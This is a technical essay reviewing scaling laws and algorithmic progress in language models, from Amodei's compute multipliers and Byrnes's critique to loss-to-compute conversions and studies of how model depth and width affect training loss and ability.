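Amodei says both that techniques do not matter very much and that companies find improvements worth a factor of 2 or even 10. He published his essay on multipliers in January 2025 and reaffirmed the Big Blob hypothesis to Patel a year later, so he has not abandoned one position for the other.

The Big Blob hypothesis and the multipliers are compatible if the hypothesis is about what it takes to reach a given level of ability and the multipliers are about how much reaching it costs. Under the hypothesis, researchers don't need a special new method for reasoning, for example, because more of the same few ingredients will be enough. In Amodei's picture, a better technique shifts the curve, and companies "simply traverse it faster" towards the same abilities.

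Some of the apparent conflict also comes from what he counts as technique. His list of things that matter includes better data and numerical stability, so progress in either is consistent with his hypothesis. Reinforcement learning is a similar case, because his original list already allowed for an objective based on reaching goals. His 2025 essay describes its use in training reasoning models as a new paradigm, but in 2026 he called it "just the same" as earlier scaling.

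The positions do conflict if someone uses the Big Blob hypothesis to argue that techniques contribute little to the speed of progress. A fourfold improvement each year compounds to about 1,000-fold in five years, so a company that kept its old methods for that long would need about 1,000 times its rivals' compute to match them. Amodei can consistently say that no single technique is indispensable, but by his own figures, techniques together have a large effect on the pace of progress.

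### A few large changes and better data

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that language models have benefited from a steady stream of large multipliers. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he sorts the improvements into five groups:

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizer, tokenizer | The transformer with well-chosen settings was important; the rest has probably added less than tenfold since 2018 |
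| Longer contexts | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but hard to quantify |
| Engineering for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower numerical precision | Large savings, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, training on the output of larger models | Important, but of unknown size |
| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, image input, tools | Important, but not really a matter of efficiency |

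A tenfold gain since 2018 is about 30% a year, far less than Amodei's factor of 4 a year. Byrnes accepts that engineering has saved a lot of money, but argues that it cannot produce exponential improvement for long, because chips cannot run at more than 100% of capacity and a number in a network cannot take up less than one bit.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and utilization drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%, and the company might record their work as a compute multiplier of 1.5. But the company now has more chips at the same utilization as before, so anyone who multiplies that 1.5 by the growth in compute will overstate the total. Byrnes remains unsure what Amodei meant, and notes that he himself has never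 trained a large language model. Still, his objection shows why a multiplier in dollars and a count of operations can lead to very different totals.

Byrnes came to the subject through an older debate about AI research. One school, which he loosely associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people who work on a machine learning problem soon approach the maximum efficiency possible with their data and hardware. The other holds that a very large number of improvements are possible, which take thousands of person-years to find and together save orders of magnitude of compute. Byrnes belongs to the first school and thinks the history of language models is evidence for it, though not strong evidence.

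He cites Beren Millidge's argument that much of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress. For example, Qwen3, a Chinese model family released in 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs far better. Its developers trained it on more data, and on data much closer to the mathematics, code and other skills that people test. Similarly, a model of GPT-4's size trained on as much text as GPT-4, but with data of GPT-3's quality, should do substantially worse.

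This argument mostly concerns benchmarks and practical uses. Byrnes expects better data to improve performance on those, but probably not to improve perplexity. The 2020 findings are all about loss. A model trained on textbooks may solve more problems than one trained on Reddit links and still be worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

### Where the readings part

The scale view depends on treating a few percent of loss as small. But by Kaplan and colleagues' conversion, offsetting a 1% increase in loss takes 22% more compute, which is about the size of the compute multipliers that Amodei says companies find most often. A researcher could read the same 1% as evidence that a detail does not matter or as a typical step in algorithmic progress.

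It is also unclear how far the insensitivity to shape extends. Brown and colleagues relied on it for a much larger model, and the broader argument extends it to optimizers and attention mechanisms. One can accept the original sweeps and still doubt either extension. For example, shape could matter more in very large models.

The three readings also depend on whether the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. If it does, Branwen's remark that the advantage is mostly about efficiency understates its importance, because a large enough efficiency gap determines what anyone can afford to build. A growing advantage also weakens the case for steady progress because, as Byrnes argues, growth in compute alone would then produce part of the measured yearly improvement. If the advantage is constant, it can explain a single jump but not continuing gains.

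The remaining disagreement is about what the measured gains consist of, and part of it is about how to classify better data. Amodei's hypothesis treats better data as part of scale, Ho and colleagues include it in their estimate of algorithmic progress, and Millidge wants to put it in its own category. Researchers could test other parts of the disagreement by training a recipe from several years ago and a current one on the same current data. If better data produced most of the gains, the old recipe should perform nearly as well as the current one. If the gains came from a long series of small improvements, the old recipe should need many times the compute to catch up.

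## Is a few percent of loss a small difference?

The 2020 team found that an awkward model shape raised loss by a small percentage. But a company training a model pays for compute, so the practical question is how much extra compute would make up the difference. The team's scaling law relates loss to compute, which gives a way to estimate this.

### The price of one percent

For training with a well-divided budget, Kaplan and colleagues fitted L = k × C^−0.050, where k is a constant. Suppose a second design has a loss higher by a fraction x at every budget, so that its curve is (1 + x) × k × C^−0.050. To match what the first design achieves with compute C, it needs an amount C′ that makes the two expressions equal:

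C′ / C = (1 + x)^(1/0.050) = (1 + x)^20

For x = 0.01 the result is 1.22, which explains the note on the team's plot that 22% more compute compensates for a 1% rise in loss. The same steps with the parameter exponent, 0.076, give the equivalent increase in model size.

| Rise in loss | Compute needed to offset it | Parameters needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22× | 1.14× |
| 3% | 1.8× | 1.5× |
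| 5% | 2.7× | 1.9× |
| 10% | 6.7× | 3.5× |

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) cites a test in which doubling the training tokens of 400-million-parameter models, and hence their compute, lowered the loss by about 4%. This is a rough check on the 2020 exponent, which predicts a 3.4% reduction from doubling compute.

The 3% gap between the 6-layer and 48-layer models corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. If shape accounts for only 2.2% and the difference in size for the rest, the factor is 1.5. Both factors are approximate, because the exponent of 0.050 describes runs that stop well before convergence and the team trained these two models for much longer.

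By the 2020 paper's own standards, a 5% difference in loss was worth announcing and a 1% difference was negligible. One of its main findings was that training to convergence wastes compute. The team estimated that a larger model, stopped early, reaches the same loss as a nearly converged smaller one with 65% less compute. That is a saving of a factor of 2.9, equivalent to about 5% of loss at the team's own rate for converting compute to loss. The team also described a model of somewhat the wrong size as needing "minimal additional compute" when it needed about 20% more, equivalent to 1% of loss.

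Ho and colleagues used the same kind of conversion to estimate the benefit of the Chinchilla compute split. For each budget, they found the lowest loss achievable under the 2020 advice, then the compute needed to reach that loss with the Chinchilla split. For models on the scale of GPT-2, the split reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75. The 48-layer model in the shape comparison has GPT-2's dimensions, so moving from 6 layers to 48 may have given about the same gain at that size as the Chinchilla split, one of the best-known improvements in language model training.

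Even reductions in loss well below 1% can be worth money. *Compute Multipliers* (2023), a researcher's blog post, calculates that a 5% saving in compute is worth about $5 million to a company with 4,000 graphics chips at $25,000 each. At the 2020 rate, that saving corresponds to a reduction in loss of a quarter of a percent. Ten independent changes that each cut loss by 1% would together have the same effect as using about 7 times the compute, if their gains multiply.

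### Equal parameters and unequal compute

The shape sweeps held the number of non-embedding parameters, N, constant, which only roughly equalizes compute. N doesn't reflect the compute needed for the vocabulary calculation, which is greater in a wide model, or for comparing tokens in attention, which is greater in a deep model because every layer does it.

At 50 million parameters, the size used in the feed-forward sweep, a substantial share of a model's operations is not reflected in N, the number of non-embedding parameters. By the operation counts that Kaplan and colleagues give, a model with 4 layers of width 1,024 performs about 212 million operations per token in the forward pass, while one with 16 layers of width 512 and the same N performs about 169 million. If the two reached the same loss after the same number of tokens, a graph of loss against N would show no difference between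 them, but the deeper model would have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 over the shallower one. In the billion-parameter comparison, the 6-layer model needs only about 7% more operations per parameter than the 48-layer one.

Comparing models at equal compute instead of equal N can even reverse their ranking, as it did for the recurrent transformers. *Compute Multipliers* recommends comparing any new architecture, optimizer or dataset with the old one at fixed compute, because almost any method can reach a good score with enough compute.

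The parameter column in the table also understates the extra compute needed to catch up. Offsetting a 3% rise in loss takes a model 1.5 times larger, and under the 2020 formulas that model should also train on about 1.2 times as much text. Multiplying the two gives the 1.8 in the compute column.

### Near the irreducible loss

Under the twentieth-power rule, all of the loss is removable. If part of it is irreducible, extra compute can reduce only the rest, and the compute needed to offset a given percentage difference in loss depends on how large the reducible part is.

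Alongside their floor of 1.69 nats, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. When a budget is divided in the best way, these combine into a compute exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154, for the part of the loss above 1.69. The required increase in compute becomes

C′ / C = [((1 + x)L − 1.69) / (L − 1.69)]^(1/0.154)

At a loss of 2.5 nats, a 3% rise adds 0.075 nats. The removable part, which is the loss above the floor, grows from 0.81 to 0.885 nats, and offsetting this takes about 1.8 times the compute. At a loss of 2.0 nats, a 3% rise adds only 0.06 nats, but the removable part is 0.31 nats, so it grows by 19%. Offsetting that takes 3.2 times the compute.

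The result near the floor depends heavily on the floor's value. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 nats and a compute exponent of 0.178. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 points from the Chinchilla data and obtained a floor of 1.91 nats and parameters that imply an exponent of 0.199. The table gives the compute needed to offset a 3% rise in loss under each fit.

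| Irreducible loss in the fit | Starting from 3.0 nats | From 2.5 nats | From 2.0 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020 formula) | 1.8× | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| 1.69 | 1.5× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.82 | 1.5× | 1.8× | 4.9× |
| 1.91 | 1.5× | 1.8× | 12× |

All four fits agree at 2.5 nats, which is close to the losses of the larger models in the 2020 experiments. A curve with a floor looks almost straight over a short range, and around 2.5 nats its slope is about the same as the 2020 line's. Some of the agreement is probably luck, because the two teams used different text and tokenizers. The figures at 2.0 nats are much less certain. In the last row, 2.0 nats is less than 0.1 nats above the floor, so a small error in the floor would change the figure several-fold.

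Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every context, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse. They wrote that the distance from the noise floor would then be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and that even a small reduction in that distance might significantly improve quality.

Because loss has a floor, a constant saving in compute also produces a smaller percentage drop in loss as models improve, which makes the method seem to be losing value. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, a method that always saves a factor of 1.8 in compute lowers loss by 3% at 2.5 nats but by only about 1.4% at 2.0 nats.

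### What the noise could hide

Random variation in loss converts to compute at the same rate. The 2020 team estimated a variation of 0.02 nats between random seeds. This is equivalent to 14% of compute for a model with 50 million parameters and a loss of 3.0 nats, and to 19% for their largest models, which had a loss of about 2.3 nats. The larger estimate of 0.05 nats, from a small model with a loss near 3.7, is equivalent to about 31%.

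A single pair of runs therefore could not reliably detect an improvement worth 10 or 20% of compute. If the standard deviation is 0.02 nats, detecting a 10% saving at a loss of 3.0 nats with reasonable confidence would take about 16 runs of each design. A sweep does better than one pair because its points should lie on a smooth curve, so some of the noise averages out. Many of the gains that Amodei calls small compute multipliers, worth about 1.2×, would still have been hard to distinguish from chance.

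The usual threshold for adopting a new method may have been higher still. Choshen and colleagues surveyed published experiments that changed one thing about a model, and found no widely adopted change supported by a difference of less than 4%. They also found reported differences of up to 3.5% between restarts of the same architecture. At the 2020 rate, a 4% difference is equivalent to using 2.2 times the compute, so researchers who ignored anything smaller would have missed many useful reductions in compute.

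Recent experiments are much more precise. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0027 nats across five seeds for a 50-million-parameter model with well-chosen settings. At that noise level, comparing one pair of runs at a loss of 3.0 nats could detect a compute saving of about 5%. The standard deviation is higher when data is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found 0.008 nats for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens.

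*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) compares four optimizers on a 125-million-parameter model, with three seeds each. The average loss was 3.350 nats with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and 3.300 with a newer optimizer called NorMuon. The four optimizers finished in the same order on every seed, and the standard deviations were at most 0.006. The gap between AdamW and NorMuon is 1.5% of the loss. At the 2020 rate, reducing the loss that much by adding compute would take roughly a third more of it.

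Precise measurements can also show that a detail does not help. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) tested an added constraint on a model's weights, using three seeds for most runs. For one version of the constraint, the results ruled out any improvement larger than 0.0046 nats at 360 million parameters and 0.0025 nats at 3.1 billion. At a loss of 2.5 nats, an improvement of 0.0025 is equivalent to about 2% of compute. Repeated runs are still uncommon at these sizes because they are expensive, and other recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters used a single run per method.

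### Constants and exponents

There is a good case for the 2020 wording, because the team's compute trend covers eight orders of magnitude and a factor of 1.8 is about a thirtieth of that range on a logarithmic axis. Someone explaining why a model trained with a million times more compute is better can safely ignore its aspect ratio.

But loss falls slowly as compute increases. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss, from 6 nats to 3, takes 2^20 (roughly a million) times the compute. By his figures, compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With the 2020 exponent, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19%. By this measure, a 3% difference is a noticeable fraction of the improvement from one generation of models to the next.

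Ord's main argument is that algorithmic progress lowers the constant in the scaling law but leaves the exponent unchanged. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so reaching accuracy a takes k × a^20 compute for some constant k. Citing estimates from Epoch AI, he says algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by about 3 each year. Because he thinks this lowers only k, doubling accuracy would still take a million times more compute, whatever the starting point. He compares this with computer science, where repeatedly lowering the constant in front of an exponential-time algorithm does not count as great progress.

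The argument explains how algorithms can improve quickly while scaling remains expensive, but the constant k still matters. Dividing k by 3 every year would shrink it by a factor of a million in under 13 years, enough to halve the loss without any extra compute. A company with a fixed budget also cares about k, because the total cost of reaching a given loss is proportional to it.

Ord's premise that the exponent stays the same is also open to question. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gain from the Chinchilla split grows from 1.75× at the scale of GPT-2 to 4× at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. A change that affected only the constant would give the same gain at both scales. Choshen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to more than 40 families of models and found that the exponents often differed dramatically, though the families also differed in their training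 data. Predictions that used part of another family's scaling law were still accurate in some cases, with an error below 1% for one 7-billion-parameter model, but were off by up to 37% in others.

Small differences in slope are hard to establish from a narrow range of sizes. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of translation models, simulated random variation of 2% in the loss, which produced a standard deviation of 0.02 in the fitted exponent. That is large relative to the 2020 exponent of 0.050, though it would be small for a steep slope. A range as wide as the 2020 team's determines the slope of a single method far more precisely. But the team varied the aspect ratio at only three sizes, from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the heads and feed-forward width at only one each. Because the loss varied randomly by nearly 1%, these tests can't show whether a 1% difference would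 stay at 1% as models grow.

"Very weak" dependence on shape rules out large effects at the sizes the team tested. A shape that multiplied the compute needed by 1,000 would have raised the loss by about 41%, which the team could not have missed. But weak dependence is compatible with a long series of improvements too small for the experiments to detect reliably. If their gains multiplied, about 35 changes that each lowered the loss by 1% would together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1,000.

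## Does shape matter beyond the range tested in 2020?

Kaplan and colleagues varied shape in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, set learning rates by model size without adjusting for depth, and compared the models by their loss. Researchers have since trained larger models, tuned deep ones more carefully, and tested what models of different shapes can do. Most of these studies found that many shapes reach nearly the same loss, but that loss rises quickly outside that range of shapes and the width of the range depends on the training recipe.

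### How much depth a given width can use

Within months, Levine and colleagues published the first detailed reply, arguing that extra layers help only if the network is wide enough to use them. They analysed a simplified transformer, without normalization or the usual nonlinear functions, and measured its capacity by separation rank, which describes how intricately a function can combine one part of its input with another. A function that just multiplies a term computed from one part by a term computed from the other has a rank of 1.

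In the simplified model, the rank grows double-exponentially with depth while the number of layers is below roughly the base-3 logarithm of the width. In that range, a shallower network can match a deeper one only if it is enormously wider. Above that threshold, depth and width add capacity at similar rates, because the width limits how many combinations the network can represent. The theoretical threshold is low, under 9 layers even at a width of 12,288, so the theory suggested the form of the relationship but not its numbers.

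To find the numbers, Levine and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and between 1 million and 600 million parameters. Among small models of equal size, the deeper ones did worse. As size increased, the deeper ones caught up and then overtook the shallower ones. The width at which this happened followed a simple rule:

ln(width) ≈ 5.039 + 0.0555 × layers

Width should therefore nearly double with every 12 extra layers. By this rule, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 should have had 42 layers instead of 24, and the full model should have had 80 instead of 96. The 80-layer figure is an extrapolation to a model almost 300 times larger than any in the experiments.

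The rule narrows the 2020 finding but does not overturn it. For 1.47 billion parameters, it gives about 43 layers, close to the 48 in the 2020 team's reference model. The rule gives the best depth but not how much worse a model performs at other depths, and the difference can be small near the optimum.

### A test at 7 billion parameters

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, made a stronger claim, that beyond a critical depth, extra layers raise the loss even though they add parameters. They trained 30 transformers with between 27 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their results for the larger models were:

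| Approximate size | Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Loss (nats) | Above the best at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 | 2,560 | 213 | 2.847 | 0.9% |
| | 24 | 1,792 | 75 | 2.821 | – |
| | 48 | 1,280 | 27 | 2.839 | 0.6% |
| | 64 | 1,152 | 18 | 2.897 | 2.7% |
| | 80 | 1,024 | 13 | 2.978 | 5.6% |
| 3 billion | 16 | 3,840 | 240 | 2.553 | 1.3% |
| | 24 | 3,072 | 128 | 2.534 | 0.6% |
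| | 40 | 2,432 | 61 | 2.519 | – |
| | 56 | 2,176 | 39 | 2.585 | 2.6% |
| | 72 | 1,792 | 25 | 2.681 | 6.4% |
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 2.298 | – |
| | 64 | 2,816 | 44 | 2.417 | 5.2% |

At 1 billion parameters, the models with 12 to 48 layers are within 1% of one another, which is broadly consistent with the 2020 sweeps. The deepest models do clearly worse. At 7 billion, the gap of 0.12 nats corresponds to about 2.7 times the compute at the 2020 conversion rate. The 64-layer model also had 7% fewer parameters and used 10% less compute, but under the 2020 scaling law its smaller size accounts for only about 0.013 nats.

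The more serious problem is that Fahim and Karim didn't tune the learning rate for each model. They used the same peak, 0.0003, regardless of size or depth, and ran each model once with the same random seed. They estimated standard errors from fluctuations in the last tenth of each run, which don't measure how results would vary with another seed or learning rate. The experiment therefore measures how well each shape works with one training setup. At 7 billion parameters, it also compares only two shapes, too few to locate an optimum.

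Their estimate of the critical depth is weaker still. For practical use, they give it as 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, which implies that GPT-3 should have had about 23 layers instead of 96. But their own best 3-billion-parameter model had 40 layers, and the formula gives 19 for its width. They also highlight a model of width 512 that did 1% worse with 24 layers than with 16. With 32 layers, the loss fell almost to the 16-layer level again, so random variation or poor tuning could explain the result.

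### Better tuning widens the range

A deeper network adds more layer outputs to the residual stream, so a learning rate that suits a shallow network may be wrong for a deep one. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested a correction called CompleteP, which scales down each layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers and adjusts the learning rates and other optimizer settings to match. With CompleteP, settings tuned on a 2-layer model also worked at 128 layers. Under older schemes, the best settings shifted as the network got deeper.

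They then repeated the 2020 aspect-ratio test at the same three sizes of 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. They trained 7 to 10 shapes at each size, with 20 tokens per parameter. They used μP as a baseline, a scheme that corrects for width but not for depth.

| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Loss with μP | Loss with CompleteP |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 (the best shape) | 2.302 | 2.286 |
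| 179 layers, width 832 (the deepest) | 2.386 | 2.330 |
| Penalty for the deepest shape | 3.6% | 1.9% |

At the 2020 rate, the penalty for extreme depth falls from about twice the compute to about one and a half times. The range of good shapes also widened. Models at this size stayed within 1% of the best loss down to an aspect ratio of about 39 with μP and about 12 with CompleteP. Better tuning thus made shape matter less, which supports the 2020 conclusion but shows that it depends partly on the training recipe.

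The result also casts doubt on the large penalties reported in "The Depth Delusion". That paper found a 5.6% penalty for a 1-billion-parameter model with an aspect ratio of 13, but Dey and colleagues kept a somewhat larger model with a ratio of 12 within 1% of the best. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups' recipes also differed in other ways. Repeating the 7-billion-parameter comparison with CompleteP would test this directly.

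In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) found that deeper models reached a lower loss for a given number of operations. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers, each on 350 billion tokens, and scaled the learning rate with model size and shape. They counted operations with a detailed formula because the usual estimate of six per parameter per token is inaccurate for extreme shapes. The larger models ranked in the same order on four collections of web text, three of which the team had not used for training.

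The Gemstones results favour wide models only when the budget is measured in computer time. Deep models do better per operation. Dey and colleagues describe the study as favouring shallow models, and blame a learning-rate rule that put deep ones at a disadvantage. If the rule did hold the deep models back, better tuning would increase their advantage per operation.

### The best shape at different sizes

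Even if a wide range of shapes works well at 1 billion parameters, the same proportions might hurt performance at 100 billion. Dey and colleagues found that the best aspect ratio rose with size, from 32 at 50 million parameters to 43 at 300 million and 62 at 1.5 billion. The rule from Levine and colleagues also implies that the ratio rises with size, and it gives 169 for a model the size of GPT-3.

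*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) found the same trend in particle physics models with 10 million to 100 million parameters. Its experiments used a separately chosen learning rate and batch size for each shape, so the tuning objection applies less to them. The best aspect ratio grew roughly with the square root of the parameter count, which means the best networks became wider while their depth stayed almost unchanged. However, the benefit of depth may differ between particle data and text.

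Very small language models gave the opposite result: the best ratio of width to depth fell as models grew. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 40 at the largest. In their fit, the best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the parameter count and the best width as the 0.27 power.

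At 50 million parameters, Dey and colleagues found the lowest loss with 16 layers, so the best depths in the two studies differ by a factor of 2.5. The studies used quite different models. Sun and colleagues' models predicted single bytes within a context of 256 bytes and had very small attention heads. Sun and colleagues also did not tune each depth separately, and they matched parameters but not compute. They say that their results do not amount to a rule for large models.

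Fahim and Karim compare the two exponents and propose that the best width should grow 2.8 times as fast as the best depth. This does not follow from their formula, because they derive it for depths at which their shape penalty is zero. At those depths, the formula predicts the same loss for every model with the same number of parameters, so it cannot be used to find a best shape.

Developers have mostly kept to moderate proportions. According to Dey and colleagues, many modern models use an aspect ratio near 100, the optimum reported in 2020. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found that three model families, GPT-3, Pythia and Farseer, lie close to the optimum predicted by the paper's formula. The paper describes this agreement as unsurprising because developers had probably tried several shapes. These families therefore provide little evidence about how much a badly chosen shape would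 hurt performance at their size.

### What the layers do

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested the 2020 team's conjecture that deep transformers behave like ensembles, in which many layers attempt roughly the same correction and their errors partly cancel. They compared it with two other ideas. One is that each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer below, and the other is that the layers take small steps along a smooth path towards the answer.

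The researchers tracked the vector, or list of numbers, that represents each token through the layers of Pythia models, a family of openly available transformers. In a model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned this vector by almost 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by about 26 degrees each. About 99.6% of tokens went through these small, even changes. In deeper models each middle layer made a smaller change, so the extra layers did not seem to add new levels of abstraction. Changes in neighbouring layers also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which is evidence against the vector following a smooth path.

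If the layers act as an ensemble, each giving an independent noisy estimate, averaging ℓ estimates reduces the typical error in proportion to 1/√ℓ. Near the optimum, loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should fall as 1/ℓ. Small artificial networks showed this pattern when they learned from a teacher network with unrelated layers. When the teacher's layers changed smoothly from one to the next, the loss fell much faster with depth once training had finished, roughly as 1/ℓ³.

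Liu and colleagues tested which pattern fits language models by fitting separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 results from the Chinchilla study. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, and the width exponent was 0.98. This is compatible with an ensemble, but the researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same exponent.

The evidence supports an amended version of the 2020 conjecture. An ensemble does benefit from more layers. What makes the loss insensitive to shape is that, at a fixed parameter count, every added layer also makes the network narrower. If both exponents are exactly 1, the size-dependent part of the loss is

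a × √ℓ + b / ℓ

where a and b are constants. The first term is the cost of limited width, and the second is the cost of limited depth. At the minimum, the slopes of the two terms cancel, and doubling the depth raises the sum by only 11%. If this sum is 0.3 nats out of a total loss of 2.4, the increase is 0.03 nats, or 1.4% of the loss.

The formula is less accurate for extreme shapes. With the same assumed numbers, it predicts that going from 32 to 179 layers raises the loss by about 8%, but Dey and colleagues measured an increase of 1.9% with CompleteP. One possible reason is that the formula was fitted to the Chinchilla models, which covered a narrow range of shapes.

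The layers are also not all interchangeable. Liu and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and traced which layers helped it answer "Seattle". An earlier group of layers retrieved information about the Space Needle, and a later group identified the city. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging happens within such groups, so a network could have several distinct stages and still contain many similar layers.

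Fahim and Karim offer a different mechanism, in which the training signal fades as it passes back through a deep network and the earliest layers hardly learn. They measured weaker signals in earlier layers, but at step 1,000, halfway through the warm-up period. Their mathematical argument gives an upper limit that grows with the number of layers, so it does not show that the signal fades.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

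Two models with the same average loss can make their errors in different places. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained more than 200 transformer configurations with 5 million to 30 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on specific tasks, including answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

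Before fine-tuning, loss depended strongly on size and weakly on shape, as in the 2020 results. After fine-tuning, the close relationship between size and performance largely disappeared. In one pair of models with the same width and roughly similar size, the 12-layer model had the lower loss, but the 32-layer model scored 1.4 to 3.4 points higher on all three groups of tasks. Of the dimensions tested, depth had the largest effect and the number of attention heads had little.

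Tay and colleagues therefore recommended making models deeper and narrower. One of their designs had half the parameters of the standard base version of T5, Google's 2019 language model, and trained 40% faster, yet performed about as well. They argued that developers usually choose between models of similar size, where a small advantage in loss can be misleading. They did not dispute that very large models outperform very small ones.

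These were encoder-decoder models, which read a whole input before producing an output, and they learned by filling in missing stretches of text. The result may not fully apply to models that predict the next token and receive their tasks in a prompt. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) cites a conflicting result from Li and colleagues, in which shape had little effect on accuracy after fine-tuning, though on only one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

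Next-token models provide some evidence that depth improves ability. Among the Gemstones models with about 1 billion parameters, average benchmark accuracy rose from 8 layers to 18 and again to 36, with roughly equal compute. But the deeper models also had lower loss, so these results do not show whether depth improves accuracy beyond its effect on loss. McLeish and colleagues could predict average benchmark error from loss quite well. Individual models fell further from the fitted curve than in an earlier study, which the researchers attributed to the wide variety of model shapes.

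In a more direct comparison from Dey and colleagues, a 179-layer model trained with CompleteP had a loss of 2.330 and a 32-layer model trained with μP had a loss of 2.302, yet both averaged 54.3% on tests of common sense, knowledge and reading. Greater depth may have helped the first model match the second despite its higher loss, but the different training schemes may also have contributed.

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, showed how this can happen in a simplified model. Their transformers used a linear form of attention and had to infer a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. Each layer improves the estimate a little, through something like one step of gradient descent.

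When the inputs in every prompt had the same statistical structure, a single layer did as well as many, provided the prompt contained enough examples, because the network could memorize that structure during training and solve the problem in one step. When the structure changed from prompt to prompt, memorizing no longer worked, and extra layers lowered the error regardless of prompt length. A network that had memorized one structure also failed when the researchers changed that structure after training. A shallow model can therefore match a deep one on data like its training data without having learned the general method.

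Bordelon and colleagues also cite experiments in which extra depth, or repeated use of the same layers, helped with Sudoku and mathematics problems. Merrill and Sabharwal found a clear advantage for depth over width in recognizing regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can identify, such as all strings containing an even number of ones. Such tasks need a chain of steps, and a network can carry out only a limited number of steps per token. These tasks make up a small part of ordinary web text, so failing at them may barely affect average loss.

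### Why developers still choose shape with care

Two shapes with equal loss can take very different amounts of time to train and run. A GPU can process the numbers within a layer in parallel, but it has to process the layers in order. When McLeish and colleagues measured their budget in GPU hours instead of operations, wider models reached a given loss sooner. Their software split each layer across several GPUs. Assigning different layers to different GPUs might have helped the deeper models, so the result depends partly on the hardware and software.

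The same delay affects users, because a model runs through all its layers for every token it writes. Dey and colleagues recommend shallow, wide models when quick responses matter. When memory is scarce, a deep, narrow model can be better, because its layers are smaller and the hardware can load them one at a time.

Wide, shallow models again have an advantage when contexts are long, because they need less memory than deep, narrow models of the same size. In the standard design, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token in the context, and each list is as long as the model is wide. The 179-layer model in Dey and colleagues' comparison would need 2.3 times as much memory for these lists as the 32-layer model, although the two have about the same number of parameters.

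Training stability also affects the choice of shape. Under the older schemes, a developer who makes a model much deeper has to search for new settings, which takes a lot of compute at full size, or risk poor results. An established shape avoids much of that search. CompleteP reduces the searching needed to try a deeper model, so a developer can give more weight to speed and memory when choosing a shape.

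## How large the measured efficiency gains are

Four months after the scaling paper, OpenAI published a result that seems to conflict with it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, training a network to match AlexNet, the landmark 2012 image-recognition system, took 44 times less compute. Tom Brown co-wrote both papers. In its announcement, *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI also thanked four of his co-authors on the scaling paper, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Alec Radford and Dario Amodei.

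### Counting the compute for a fixed result

Hernandez and Brown measured how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell over time. Their target was AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and noted when in training each one reached that score. They calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per image, the images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes to that point.

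EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer training passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it took 44 times less compute to train. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by a factor of 1.68 a year. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made computing 11 times cheaper.

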